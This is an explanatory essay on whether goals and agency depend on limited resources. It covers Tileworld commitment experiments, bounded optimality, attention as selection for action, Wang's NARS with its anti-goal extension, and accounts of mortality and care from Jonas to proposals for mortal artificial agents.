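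*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (March 2026) compares a language model to a table whose entries are short calculations rather than answers. The post argues that the models of early 2026 were capable without pursuing goals relentlessly, and that they seemed to try one ready-made strategy after another instead of searching for a plan. Some readers replied that people mostly rely on shortcuts too, and that language models do search when they work as agents. *Against LLM reductionism* (2023) had already countered the comparison with evidence that models can learn general algorithms and use internal representations of the world. The 2026 post concedes that the comparison fits less well when a model writes out a long chain of reasoning, which lets it carry out many more steps in sequence.

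## Tileworld: what plans and attention are for when thinking has a cost

Unlike a lookup table, which answers at once, an agent that works out its actions takes time, and the world may change before it finishes. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave this as one of two reasons why people make plans.

### Intentions as settled questions

Bratman holds that an intention is a commitment, which is more than a strong desire. Suppose Nadia decides on Monday to paint her kitchen on Saturday. Before Monday, painting was one of several things she might have liked to do. Now that she has decided, she has to work out how to get paint before Saturday, and she can turn down a hike that day without comparing hiking with painting. Her plan is only partial, because she hasn't decided which wall to paint first, and she can leave that until she starts.

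In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this account into a design for a machine, which later writers call IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes how it works. The machine stores beliefs, desires, intentions organised into plans, and a library of the plans it knows how to carry out. When a new option comes up, a filter discards it if it conflicts with the current plan. The machine then compares the options that pass the filter and may add a new intention. A filter override lets through a few conflicting options that look important. If Nadia's sister goes into labour on Saturday morning, Nadia will reconsider her plan to paint the kitchen, though she may still decide to paint it.

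The override has to take less computation than deliberation, since otherwise the machine might as well deliberate about everything. Cariani points out that it must therefore sometimes be wrong, because if it let through exactly the options deliberation would choose, the machine would not need to deliberate. He also says that an agent with effectively unlimited computation doesn't need both layers. Pollack and her colleague Marc Ringuette had made a similar point about very simple deliberation, where "it may be redundant to posit separate deliberation and filtering processes" (quoted by Cariani). If they are right, committing to a plan should become less useful as deliberation takes less computation.

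### A grid with holes that come and go

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated world for testing such ideas. A robot pushes tiles around a grid and scores points by filling holes with them. Holes appear and vanish while the robot thinks or moves, at rates the experimenter sets.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare different degrees of commitment. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders before every step. The experimenter can vary how fast the world changes relative to the agent and how many time steps the agent needs to form a plan. Kinny and Georgeff found that commitment can improve performance, and that the right amount depends on how fast the world changes.

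When planning takes time, frequent replanning can slow an agent down. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and making a plan takes *p* steps. An agent that plans once needs 10 + *p* steps to reach the hole, and one that replans before every step needs 10 + 10*p*. If *p* = 2, the first agent needs 12 steps and the second needs 30, but if *p* = 0, both need 10.

Replanning is useful only if something might change. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the hole vanishes just after the third step. The bold agent walks the other seven steps anyway. The cautious agent gives up after three steps and three rounds of planning, so the time it spends on the task is on average (1 + *p*)(10 − 7*q*). This is less than 10 + *p* whenever

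*q* > 9*p* / 7(1 + *p*).

| Planning cost *p* | Steps if it plans once | Steps if it replans every time and the hole stays | Replanning is better if the chance of vanishing is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 86% |
| 1 | 11 | 20 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 11 | 12% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

As planning time falls to zero, even a tiny chance of change makes replanning at every step worthwhile. In this calculation, boldness's only advantage is that it saves planning time.

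### What happened when planning was free

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran the comparison with planning costs of 0, 1, 2 and 4. Their version of Tileworld had no tiles to push. The agent moved around a 20 by 20 grid and scored 10 points for every hole it reached. It could see the whole grid, and it always planned the fastest route to the nearest hole. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score, over 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting.

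At a planning cost of 4, the cautious agent's performance suffered most because it replanned after every step. When the planning cost was zero, it did better than the bold agent once the rate of change passed about 28. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 clock ticks, so if a rate of 28 means 28 ticks per move, they lasted between about 9 and 34 moves. The average distance between two random squares on this grid is about 9 moves, so the cautious agent seems to have started doing better at roughly the point where holes began to vanish before an agent could reach them.

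In slower worlds the bold agent still won, even though planning took no time. The rule of heading for the nearest hole is a more likely explanation than Schut and Wooldridge's, which is that it's natural for an agent to stick to its plan if little is likely to change. Their explanation doesn't show why instant replanning would do any harm, since an agent that reconsiders can always choose the same plan again.

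Suppose the agent is in a corridor, five squares to the left of a hole. After it has moved two squares, a new hole opens where it started. The new hole is two squares away and the old one three, so a cautious agent turns back. It fills the new hole on its fourth move and would reach the old one on its ninth, but the old hole vanishes after the seventh. A bold agent keeps going, filling the old hole on its fifth move and the new one on its tenth. An agent that compared whole routes, and allowed for older holes tending to vanish sooner, could have reconsidered at every step and still filled both holes.

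The agent in this experiment therefore has limited processing even when planning takes no time, because it still looks only as far as the nearest hole. Commitment can compensate for poor planning as well as slow planning, and unlimited processing would remove both reasons for commitment.

Schut and Wooldridge's third agent decided for itself when to reconsider. It kept going as long as

distance to its hole < average distance across the grid / number of new holes expected since it last deliberated.

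For example, with an average distance of 9 and three new holes expected, it would keep going only if its hole was less than 3 moves away. When planning took no time, this agent outperformed both others at every rate of change. It also became less committed as planning took longer, which is the opposite of what one would expect if agents commit themselves to reduce time spent planning. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes appear during a longer planning period, which makes reconsidering more attractive. But the rule above doesn't include planning time at all, so the result is little evidence of what an agent should do when it takes that time into account.

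*Learning When to Plan* (2025) also found that planning too often can do harm. It tested agents in a survival game called Crafter and in a search through a partly hidden graph. In both, agents did best when they planned at an intermediate, "Goldilocks" frequency. The paper's explanation is that excessive replanning makes behaviour unstable as well as using up computation.

An agent also loses less by deliberating when the world changes more slowly. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. She used an expanded Tileworld, with fuel to maintain and tiles of different shapes, because the original gave agents very little to deliberate about. The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate. The gap was widest at intermediate rates and was not statistically significant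 at the slowest or fastest rate.

Pollack explains that agents in a slow world usually have time to consider all their options, so a filter saves them little. In a faster world it saves them more, but they also lose more when they miss opportunities by ignoring new options. Beyond a certain speed, these losses reduce the benefit of commitment without cancelling it. The results at the slowest setting fit the prediction that commitment matters less when an agent has plenty of time to think, but scores there varied so much that they could have hidden a modest benefit.

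The agents kept the same goal through all of these changes. At a planning cost of 0, they scored points for the same holes as at a cost of 4 and still had to decide which hole to visit first. They could only be in one place at a time, and they could not score from a hole once it vanished. This is a structural scarcity of opportunities rather than of computation.

### Coordination when deliberation is free

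Bratman's second reason for planning is that it organises what people do over time and with each other. Ferrero's *Introduction to Part 7* (2022), from a handbook on agency, illustrates this with growing food in a garden and playing in a string quartet. A gardener who digs a bed in March relies on herself to plant it in April, much as a violinist relies on the cellist to come in on time. Bratman calls this acting together with oneself over time.

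If thinking took no time or effort and a gardener always wanted the same things, she would not need to store her intentions. She could work out in March that planting in April will be worthwhile, then work it out again in April and reach the same answer. Even a tie between beans and peas would do no harm, because once she had put up poles for the beans, beans would be the better choice. AIXI likewise recalculates everything in each cycle.

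Free deliberation helps her less if her preferences change. In April she may prefer to lie in a hammock, and more thought won't make her want to plant. Ferrero notes that people have to sustain long projects through such changes, which become more likely as time passes. A commitment that holds against temptation would still be useful to her, just as Eve needed to bind herself before she started on the apple. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping it would be rational. Chrisoula Andreou, a philosopher whose work Ferrero also summarises, asks why a person's present self should give priority to what an earlier self valued.

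The need for coordination is easier to see when other people are involved. Omar and Lena want to have lunch together and like two cafés equally well. Each can work out every consequence of going to either café and still not know where to go, because the right choice depends on where the other goes. Omar can solve the problem by telling Lena that he will be at the north café. He can then reconsider on the way as often as he likes, because he now expects her to be there and will reach the same conclusion each time. When deliberation uses no resources, he has no need to avoid reconsidering, but he and Lena still have to settle on a café.

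Lena might also help Omar move house today because he has promised to help her tomorrow. If he cares only about his own convenience, he will have no reason to help her tomorrow, because he will already have had her help. She needs him to be someone who keeps his commitments, and extra computing power wouldn't make him one. So part of Bratman's second reason would still apply even if deliberation took no time or computing power. That part depends on changing preferences and the presence of other agents, not on limited processing.

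### The best program for a given machine

An agent with limited processing has to decide when to stop thinking. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as one more action, with a value of its own. In outline, their rule is

value of thinking = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time it takes.

The agent thinks as long as this value is positive, and otherwise acts. It should think whenever that is likely to improve its action if delay does no harm, but often act on its first idea if delay does a lot of harm. Working out the value of thinking also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. Russell and Wefald therefore let the agent estimate the value one step ahead instead of considering every possible train of thought.

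Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress in 1995 by asking about the whole program instead of each decision. They called a program bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same surroundings. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, survey this idea along with other ways of controlling deliberation. In symbols,

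best(*M*) = arg max(*l* ∈ *L*(*M*)) *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*, *U*),

where *M* is the machine, *L*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run, *E* is the kind of environment it will face, *U* is the utility function, and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l*. A designer can do this comparison in advance, so the agent doesn't have to spend its own time on it.

Suppose a robot sorts parcels that arrive every three seconds, and any parcel it doesn't reach in time goes to the wrong place. A quick program takes one second per parcel and gets 80 per cent right. A careful program takes five seconds and gets 99 per cent right. In fifteen seconds, five parcels arrive. The quick program sorts four correctly on average, while the careful one has time for only three and averages 2.97. On a machine ten times as fast, the careful program takes half a second per parcel and averages 4.95 out of five, so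 it becomes the better choice.

The best program changes with the machine, but the goal of sorting parcels correctly stays the same. In the formula, *U* and *M* are likewise separate inputs. Bounded optimality takes the goal as given and explains how an agent should pursue it within its limits. On a machine with unlimited processing and memory, a planner and a giant lookup table could tie for best under the formula.

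*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) connects limits to agency more closely. It contrasts an ordinary computer process, which executes a program, with an agent, which pursues a goal "under bounded resources". It argues that an agent must keep deciding how much computation, money and human attention to use for each decision, and how much risk to take, so managing its limits is part of its work.

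Its working definition, however, has only four parts: a goal, a generator of courses of action, a memory, and a set of available actions and observations. None of these has to be limited, so a system with unlimited processing could have all four and count as an agent under this definition, even if its generator worked out a new course of action for every situation. The proposal does give good reasons to budget resources in the agents people actually build.

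### One arm and two cups

Attention looks like another response to limited processing. In the late 1950s the psychologist Donald Broadbent compared it to a filter that protects a channel of limited capacity in the brain. On this view, a system that could process everything would not need to attend to anything in particular. It also would not need to rank what to think about first, which the reasoning system NARS does with priority queues.

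The psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann rejected this explanation in 1987. They argued that an animal has to select because its one body cannot do two incompatible things at once. However much information it takes in, only some of that information can guide its next movement. Neumann thought that much of what looks like a limit on processing results from this selection.

Imagine a robot with one arm and unlimited processing. It knows the exact positions of two cups, one 30 centimetres to its left and the other 30 centimetres to its right. If it let both positions guide its hand equally, it would reach for the midpoint and miss both cups. To pick one up, it has to let that cup's position guide its hand and keep the other's from interfering, however much processing it has.

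The philosopher Wayne Wu has built a theory of action on the same idea. An agent usually perceives many things and could respond to each in many ways. To act, it has to connect some of what it perceives to one of its possible responses. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem and thinks attention is part of solving it.

A defender of Broadbent could object that the robot hasn't ignored anything. It used its knowledge of both cups to decide which to take, so calling its choice "attention" only gives a new name to choosing an action. But an experimenter could tell the two apart by moving each cup a centimetre in turn while the robot reaches for the left one. The robot would know about both movements, but its hand would follow only the left cup's.

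In 1972 Allport and two colleagues asked pianists to sight-read music while repeating aloud speech they heard through headphones. The pianists did both with little loss, which is hard to explain if everything has to pass through one narrow channel. The actions didn't conflict, since hands and voice can work at the same time. The experiment doesn't rule out a limit on total capacity, because the two tasks together may not have reached it. Human attention could easily involve both selection that prevents conflicting actions and selection that saves processing, and only the second would become unnecessary if processing were unlimited.

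Someone who thinks agency requires finite resources might say that the robot has too few arms. A second arm would let it lift both cups, but it would still have to send each hand to a different cup. And if it only ever wants one cup at a time, and both stay where they are, having one arm doesn't permanently deprive it of either cup, because it can always come back for the other.

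## NARS: intelligence defined by insufficient resources

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He therefore thinks a system that never runs short of resources isn't intelligent, whereas the Tileworld experimenters could set thinking time to zero and still have an agent to study. Since the 1990s Wang has developed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program based on this principle.

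Having insufficient resources is a stronger condition than having limited ones. A pocket calculator has limited memory, but the memory is sufficient because the calculator accepts only sums it can handle. Wang excludes such cases with three requirements. The system must be finite, with a roughly constant speed and a memory that it manages itself, without relying on a user to decide what to delete. It must work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value the longer it takes. It must also be open, accepting tasks beyond its current skills and information that contradicts its beliefs.

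Wang uses "adaptation" to mean that the system uses its past experience to predict what will happen and to decide where its resources should go. A system adapts by attempting this, whether or not it succeeds. A delivery robot that learns the quickest route through a building has adapted even if builders wall up the corridor overnight. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. He doesn't claim that intelligence always works better, since a fixed program is usually simpler and faster in a stable environment, and neither helps in a chaotic one.

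### Beliefs that new evidence can always change

Because NARS is open, it can't treat any belief about the world as final. It gives each belief two numbers instead of a single probability. If *w* is the total amount of evidence and *w*⁺ the part that supports the belief, then

frequency = *w*⁺/*w* and confidence = *w*/(*w* + *k*),

where *k* is a constant, usually 1. Suppose a caretaker robot has seen the office lift working on nine Mondays out of ten. Its belief that the lift works on Mondays has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. If the lift then fails on the next three Mondays, the frequency drops to 9/13, or 0.69, but the confidence rises to 0.93 because the belief now rests on more evidence. Confidence never reaches 1, however much evidence comes in.

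Each step of deduction lowers confidence. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) gives the rule, in which the confidence of a conclusion is the product of both premises' frequencies and confidences. If every link in a chain has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the conclusion has a confidence of 0.81 after two links and 0.48 after seven, which is slightly less than the 0.5 that comes from one direct observation.

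A reasoner needs these numbers because its knowledge is limited. Even a robot with unlimited processing would need some way to record how well its evidence supports a belief, since it couldn't work out next Monday's lift failures in advance.

### Tasks that compete for processing

NARS usually has many tasks under way and too little computation to finish them all, so it divides its computation among them according to priorities that it sets from experience. Wang says that attention, forgetting and the association of ideas all result from this division, without a separate mechanism for each.

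In a hypothetical example, the caretaker robot is alone in the building at night with two tasks. It has to find out why a smoke alarm went off, and it has an old question from a visitor about the name of a plant in the lobby. The numbers and rules below are invented for illustration. In each cycle, the robot works on one task, chosen with a probability proportional to the task's priority, and that task then loses a fifth of its priority.

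| Cycle | Priority of the alarm | Priority of the plant | Chance of picking the alarm | Task picked | Best answer to it so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% | Alarm | Burnt toast |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 71% | Alarm | An electrical fault, since nobody is in the kitchen |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 66% | Plant | Some kind of fig |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 80% | Alarm | A fault in the server room |
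| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 76% | Alarm | An overheated battery in the server room |

Just before cycle 4, a heat sensor in the server room gives a high reading, which raises the alarm's priority to 0.95. After cycle 5, the fire brigade asks the robot to unlock the front door, a new task with a priority of 0.9. If the robot has room for only two tasks, it forgets the one with the lowest priority, which is the plant.

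The robot can answer whenever someone asks. After cycle 2 it would send the fire brigade to look for an electrical fault, and after cycle 4 it could name the room. *Intelligence under restriction*, a section of Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, contrasts this with an ordinary algorithm that takes three seconds. That algorithm has no answer after two seconds, and waiting seven seconds doesn't improve the answer it gives after three.

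With unlimited processing, the robot would pursue both questions as far as the evidence allowed before it had to move. It would not need to rank its thoughts or forget the plant. It would still need the heat reading to locate the fault. It would also have to go to the server room before the lobby, because it has only one body and a fire does more harm than an unidentified plant. Scarce computation explains why the robot ranks its thoughts, but not why it ranks a fire above a plant.

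### Goals that conflict

A goal in NARS is an event that the system tries to bring about. According to Xu, its strength is the truth-value of the statement

*G* ⇒ *D*,

where *G* is the event and *D* stands for the system's desired state as a whole. A goal therefore has a frequency and a confidence, like a belief, and evidence can strengthen or weaken it.

Suppose the caretaker robot has instructions to clean the lobby by morning and keep the building quiet at night. Vacuuming serves the first goal but harms the second. If six units of evidence favour vacuuming and two count against it, the goal of vacuuming has a frequency of 0.75. Complaints from people working late might add four units against, which would lower the frequency to 0.5. The robot can start with conflicting goals and revise them later.

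Xu, drawing on earlier work by Wang, lists three sources of goals: what designers build into the body, what comes from outside (such as spoken instructions), and what the system derives for itself. Over time these may give the system distinctive purposes, and limited memory could contribute to this. The robot might start tidying the lobby because visitors like it, then forget the reason and keep tidying after the visitors stop coming. AIXI, which recomputes everything in every cycle, would stop as soon as tidying no longer earned a reward.

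A goal whose origin has been forgotten still doesn't meet the stricter standard of agency, because the robot tidies out of something like habit rather than need. A system with insufficient resources can also have goals that stay under its designers' control. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) adopted Wang's assumption for a different system, AERA, which learned to hold spoken conversations by watching people. AERA can postpone or drop goals when resources run short, but its designers set its mission and prevent it from rewriting the part that manages its motivations.

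### Would NARS turn into AIXI if it had enough resources?

Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits to their goal-based definition of intelligence and rejected the idea as "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They also argue that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

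*Intelligence under restriction* replies that a theory can idealise its subject so far that it leaves out a defining feature, and that limited resources are a defining feature of intelligence. Systems with and without limits have "fundamentally different properties", and a limited system does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. If this is right, AIXI isn't a standard that practical systems approach.

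Wang doesn't prove this claim there, but the logic behind NARS contains an example that supports it. Xu explains that this logic starts from an idealised one, called Inheritance Logic, for a system with sufficient knowledge and resources. In that idealised logic, a statement is true if it follows from what the system knows, and false otherwise. If NARS observes a switch that works 70 per cent of the time, the confidence of its belief approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, but the frequency stays near 0.7, so the belief never becomes simply true or false. Hutter's lazy agents are a similar case, because each agent with a finite life eventually acts, but the agent he gets by letting that life grow without limit never does.

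Other limited systems do approach an unlimited one. For example, a computer can get closer and closer to the choices of the version of AIXI that has a reflective oracle. Whether more resources close the gap therefore depends on which two systems are compared, and Wang's "need not" is right only in the sense that the gap doesn't close for every pair.

Wang also objects to AIXI directly, arguing that every real test of intelligence has a time limit and that people don't usually call it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best. This is a fair description of how people use the word, but speed wouldn't count against a candidate who instantly answered every exam question correctly. His claim that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment is too strong. In the AIXI model, the environment responds to actions by a fixed rule, but those actions can still change the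 environment's state, for example by unlocking a door that then stays unlocked.

Wang writes that a system needs to adapt only when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. The example of AIXI and the risky action suggests that insufficient knowledge is enough, since AIXI had unlimited computation but still had to try the action and adapt to the result. If adapting is the most important part of Wang's definition, AIXI meets that part without a shortage of resources.

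### What the definition can prove

If "intelligent" means "adapting with insufficient resources", a system with unlimited resources isn't intelligent. This is true by definition and doesn't show what such a system could do. Wang calls his proposal a working definition and judges it by four criteria taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He says he isn't calling Legg and Hutter's definition wrong, only different from his. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, likewise describes Wang's article as an argument for a particular working definition and the research project that goes with it.

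Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang offers only a theory of what intelligence is. If so, an intelligent system that never ran short of resources would refute it. Either Wang has chosen a meaning for the word, in which case no such system could count against him, or he has made a claim about intelligence as people already understand it, in which case he has to deal with counterexamples.

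Neither reading makes scarcity a condition of having goals. Wang contrasts intelligence with instinct, and an instinctive system can pursue a goal. A cheetah that chased gazelles by instinct alone would still turn left when the gazelle did, and a fixed chess program still plays for checkmate.

The theory of goals in NARS also suggests that a goal can be defined without scarcity. Xu first defines a goal in the idealised logic, where knowledge and resources are sufficient, and then adapts the definition to a system that lacks them. In the idealised logic, every event that the system doesn't desire counts as one to avoid. Under scarcity, desires come in degrees, new evidence can overturn them, and the system may have no attitude to an event because it has no evidence about it. Xu uses the idealised logic as a step in the design, and NARS never runs it. But anyone who thinks a goal makes no sense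 without scarcity would have to explain what is incoherent in the idealised definition.

### Bees and helpless composers

*Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) collects commentaries on Wang's article for the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and a response from Wang. Two of the commentaries are closely relevant to whether goals depend on scarcity.

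Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls Wang's definition the most important so far. He thinks a shortage of knowledge and resources is unavoidable because thinking always takes time and energy, and because the world is full of novelty. Even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interacting details to work out in advance and store in a lookup table.

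Thórisson wants to change the word "adaptation", however, because it also covers evolution and sand taking the shape of a bucket. An intelligent system can accept arbitrary constraints from itself or others, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking any, but nobody can give evolution an arbitrary goal. He therefore adds that the adaptation must be "discretionarily constrained". This is a problem for the argument from scarcity, because evolving populations adapt with limited food and space and no knowledge of the future, yet on his account they lack the capacity for goals that thinking has. He has to add that capacity to the definition separately, so insufficient resources don't supply it.

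Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept that coping with shortage is a key sign of intelligence but think success at tasks should count for more. They describe two kinds of system that Wang's definition might miss. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it hardly ever runs short. A bee, for example, navigates by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days, and a running track of its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does something brilliant but copes badly with shortage, like a composer of great symphonies who can't reliably feed or dress himself.

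Wang's article already contains much of an answer to these counterexamples. The insufficiency concerns a system's overall situation, so a bee that always finds its hive may still have too few resources for other tasks. The composer is a weaker counterexample than he seems, because he has to write a good symphony without any known procedure that guarantees one. Wang also has a reason not to measure intelligence by success. NARS starts with few skills and learns the rest, so what it can do depends mostly on its experience. A program built for one test could pass it without being able to learn anything else.

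The difficult case is an expert with plenty of knowledge and resources in every domain, which Crosby and Shevlin think we could still call intelligent. *Intelligence under restriction* implies that such an expert no longer needs intelligence. Wang says that solving a problem takes intelligence only until someone has a complete method for it, after which computation is enough. He thinks it "just fair" that people stop calling a program intelligent once it works. He may be right about the word "intelligent", but a bee with perfect navigation would still pursue the goal of getting home and correct its course in a crosswind.

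### Rewarding economy without requiring scarcity

Ben Goertzel, who has led several projects to build general AI, wants a theory of intelligence to take account of resources but doesn't require a system to run short of them. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence (2010)* introduced his measure, and Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates it. With the notation slightly simplified, it is

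Π(π) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) · *γ*(*g*, *μ*) · *τ*(*T*) · *η*(*Q*) · *V*/*Q*.

The sum runs over environments *μ*, goals *g*, periods of time *T* and amounts of resources *Q*. The weights *ν* and *γ* set how much each environment and each goal counts. *τ* is 1 if *T* is a sensible period over which to judge the goal, and 0 otherwise. *V* is how far the agent π can expect to achieve the goal, and *η*(*Q*) is the probability that it uses *Q* units of resources in doing so.

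For a single goal, an agent that achieves 0.9 with 10 units scores 0.09, while one that achieves 0.6 with 2 units scores 0.3. The measure depends on how much an agent uses, not how much it has. An agent with an endless supply that achieved 0.6 using only 2 units would also score 0.3, although by Wang's definition it wouldn't be intelligent. The formula takes the goals as inputs, and another version by Goertzel keeps them but leaves out *Q*.

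Dividing by *Q* has some odd effects. An agent that achieves almost nothing, say 0.01, scores 10 if it uses only a thousandth of a unit. Erratic resource use also raises the score. An agent that uses 1 unit half the time and 9 the other half averages 5 units, but it scores almost three times as much as one that always uses 5 and achieves the same. Goertzel also combines time, memory and energy into one number, which requires an exchange rate between them. He mentions an alternative that keeps them separate and looks for good trade-offs. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we can sometimes compare two things even when we have no natural unit for measuring them.

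Goertzel and Wang also disagree about AIXI. Goertzel regards AIXI's computable relative, AIXI*tl*, as hopelessly impractical, but thinks practical systems do something similar using clever shortcuts instead of exhaustive search. On his view, scarcity forces an agent to find a more efficient way to pursue a goal that an unlimited agent could also pursue.

### Avoiding harm and pursuing its absence

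NARS remains a research system, with at least two working implementations, OpenNARS and OpenNARS for Applications. Wang published a second edition of his book on its logic in September 2025. In July 2026, Xu of Temple University showed that a common way of writing goals in NARS leads to absurd behaviour. Xu developed the idea in discussion with Wang.

Designers usually express "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Suppose NARS believes that pressing a button is followed by no hurt 90 per cent of the time, but that pressing it while a light is on is followed by hurt 70 per cent of the time. NARS should leave the button alone when the light is on, and has no need to press it when the light is off. But because pressing is usually followed by "not hurt", NARS adopts pressing as a goal. It may press even when the light is on, because 90 per cent is more than 70 per cent. By the same reasoning,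 a person could conclude that they should whistle to avoid being struck by lightning, since whistling is nearly always followed by not being struck.

Extra processing wouldn't help, because the conclusion follows from the rules. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help either, since pressing usually isn't followed by hurt. To fix this, Xu adds a separate kind of statement, the anti-goal, for events to avoid. Whatever leads to an anti-goal becomes an anti-goal too, so the system refrains from pressing when the light is on. To act against a harm, the system needs evidence that the harm follows if it does nothing and doesn't follow if it acts.

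Xu tested this in a small simulation with a light, a button, food and hurt. The system pressed at random for 80 cycles to learn what happened, then chose for itself for another 80. It behaved as Xu intended in all four cases, pressing to get food or prevent hurt, and holding back when pressing would cause hurt or stop food from arriving. The tests don't show how the new rules would work in a system with thousands of competing beliefs, where priorities and forgetting would matter much more.

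Xu also leaves open how a system might acquire its motivations. In all four cases, Xu supplied the desire for food and the aversion to hurt as inputs.

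## Machines that must keep themselves running

A mouse naturally has the desire for food and the aversion to hurt that Xu gave NARS, and it would soon die without them. Some philosophers hold that a system can have goals of its own only if it can cease to exist, and a few researchers now build artificial agents around that idea.

### Metabolism as a source of goals

Unlike a stone, a mouse lasts only by replacing its matter, so it has to keep eating, breathing and getting rid of waste. The philosopher Hans Jonas drew on this difference in *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife, where he describes life as "an organizing form which has itself for a goal". On this view, the mouse's own existence makes food good for it and poison bad for it, without anyone assigning it a goal. Jonas later held that a machine that seeks goals is still far from one that generates values. A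 guided missile destroys itself by reaching its target, so its goal can hardly come from a need to go on existing.

A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. But as *Living systems* points out, nobody thinks that a flame burns wax in order to preserve itself, or that it values oxygen. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo offers a way to tell flames from organisms. He argues that the theory of autopoiesis, which defines living things by their continuous production of themselves, needs to add adaptivity, an organism's ability to regulate itself according to what it needs to stay alive. A mouse has this ability, since it looks for food before it starves, but a flame doesn't burn more slowly when its wax is running out.

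Fragility alone is not enough to give a system a goal. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrates them with a glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid in the Game of Life simulation. A stray cell can break up a glider, but the glider does nothing to avoid it.

It is harder to settle whether the danger of ceasing to exist is *necessary* for having a goal. Jonas describes one way a system can get a standard of its own, and there may be others. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and dies soon afterwards, so even some goals of living things don't serve the animal's own survival. A defender of Jonas can reply that only a living thing could have come to care about spawning, but that makes survival part of how the goal arose, not part of the goal itself. Di Paolo has suggested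 building robots with habits that last only as long as the robot keeps practising them. In such a robot, a habit could cease to exist even if the robot itself was in no danger.

### From mortality to care

The philosopher Martin Heidegger, with whom Jonas had studied, connected goals to death in a different way. He used the word "care" (*Sorge*) for the way our lives matter to us, and thought that we understand our possibilities in light of the fact that they will end. On this argument, an agent whose possibilities could never run out would have nothing at stake in choosing among them, and so no reason to care.

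*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) applies Heidegger's account of care to machine learning. It argues that a model can be 60 per cent confident in one interpretation and 40 per cent in another, but because it lacks care, it cannot recognise when a situation calls for committing to one of them. Nor can it ask whether it should be optimising at all. Shakeri offers this as an interpretation, not a proof. Even if it is right, the ability the model lacks is questioning its goals, which a mouse cannot do either. Heidegger's standard is therefore more demanding than Jonas's, and failing it doesn't show that a system has no goals of its own.

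Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, turn Heidegger's idea into a proposal for engineers. In most simulations, an agent that "dies" simply restarts. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal only if it can enter a state from which it cannot continue and nobody resets it. They expect such an agent to protect its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence what happens next. If each action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about in a given time. A cleaning robot that can reach any of 16 rooms has 4 bits of empowerment. When its battery is low and it can reach only two, it has 1 bit. With a flat battery it can only stay where it is, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

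Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a machine that must keep itself running could come to care for others, because other agents can open or close its options. Over a long enough period, it may keep more of its own options by protecting theirs, and may come to treat them as part of itself. This is plausible when those others can help it in return. It is less plausible for care of the elderly, one of the uses they have in mind, because a dying patient can do little to increase a robot's options. In an experiment they cite, agents did not help a partner when they merely observed its needs, only when those needs formed part of their own drive. The experiment shows how a designer can build care in, but it does not show that care follows from being mortal.

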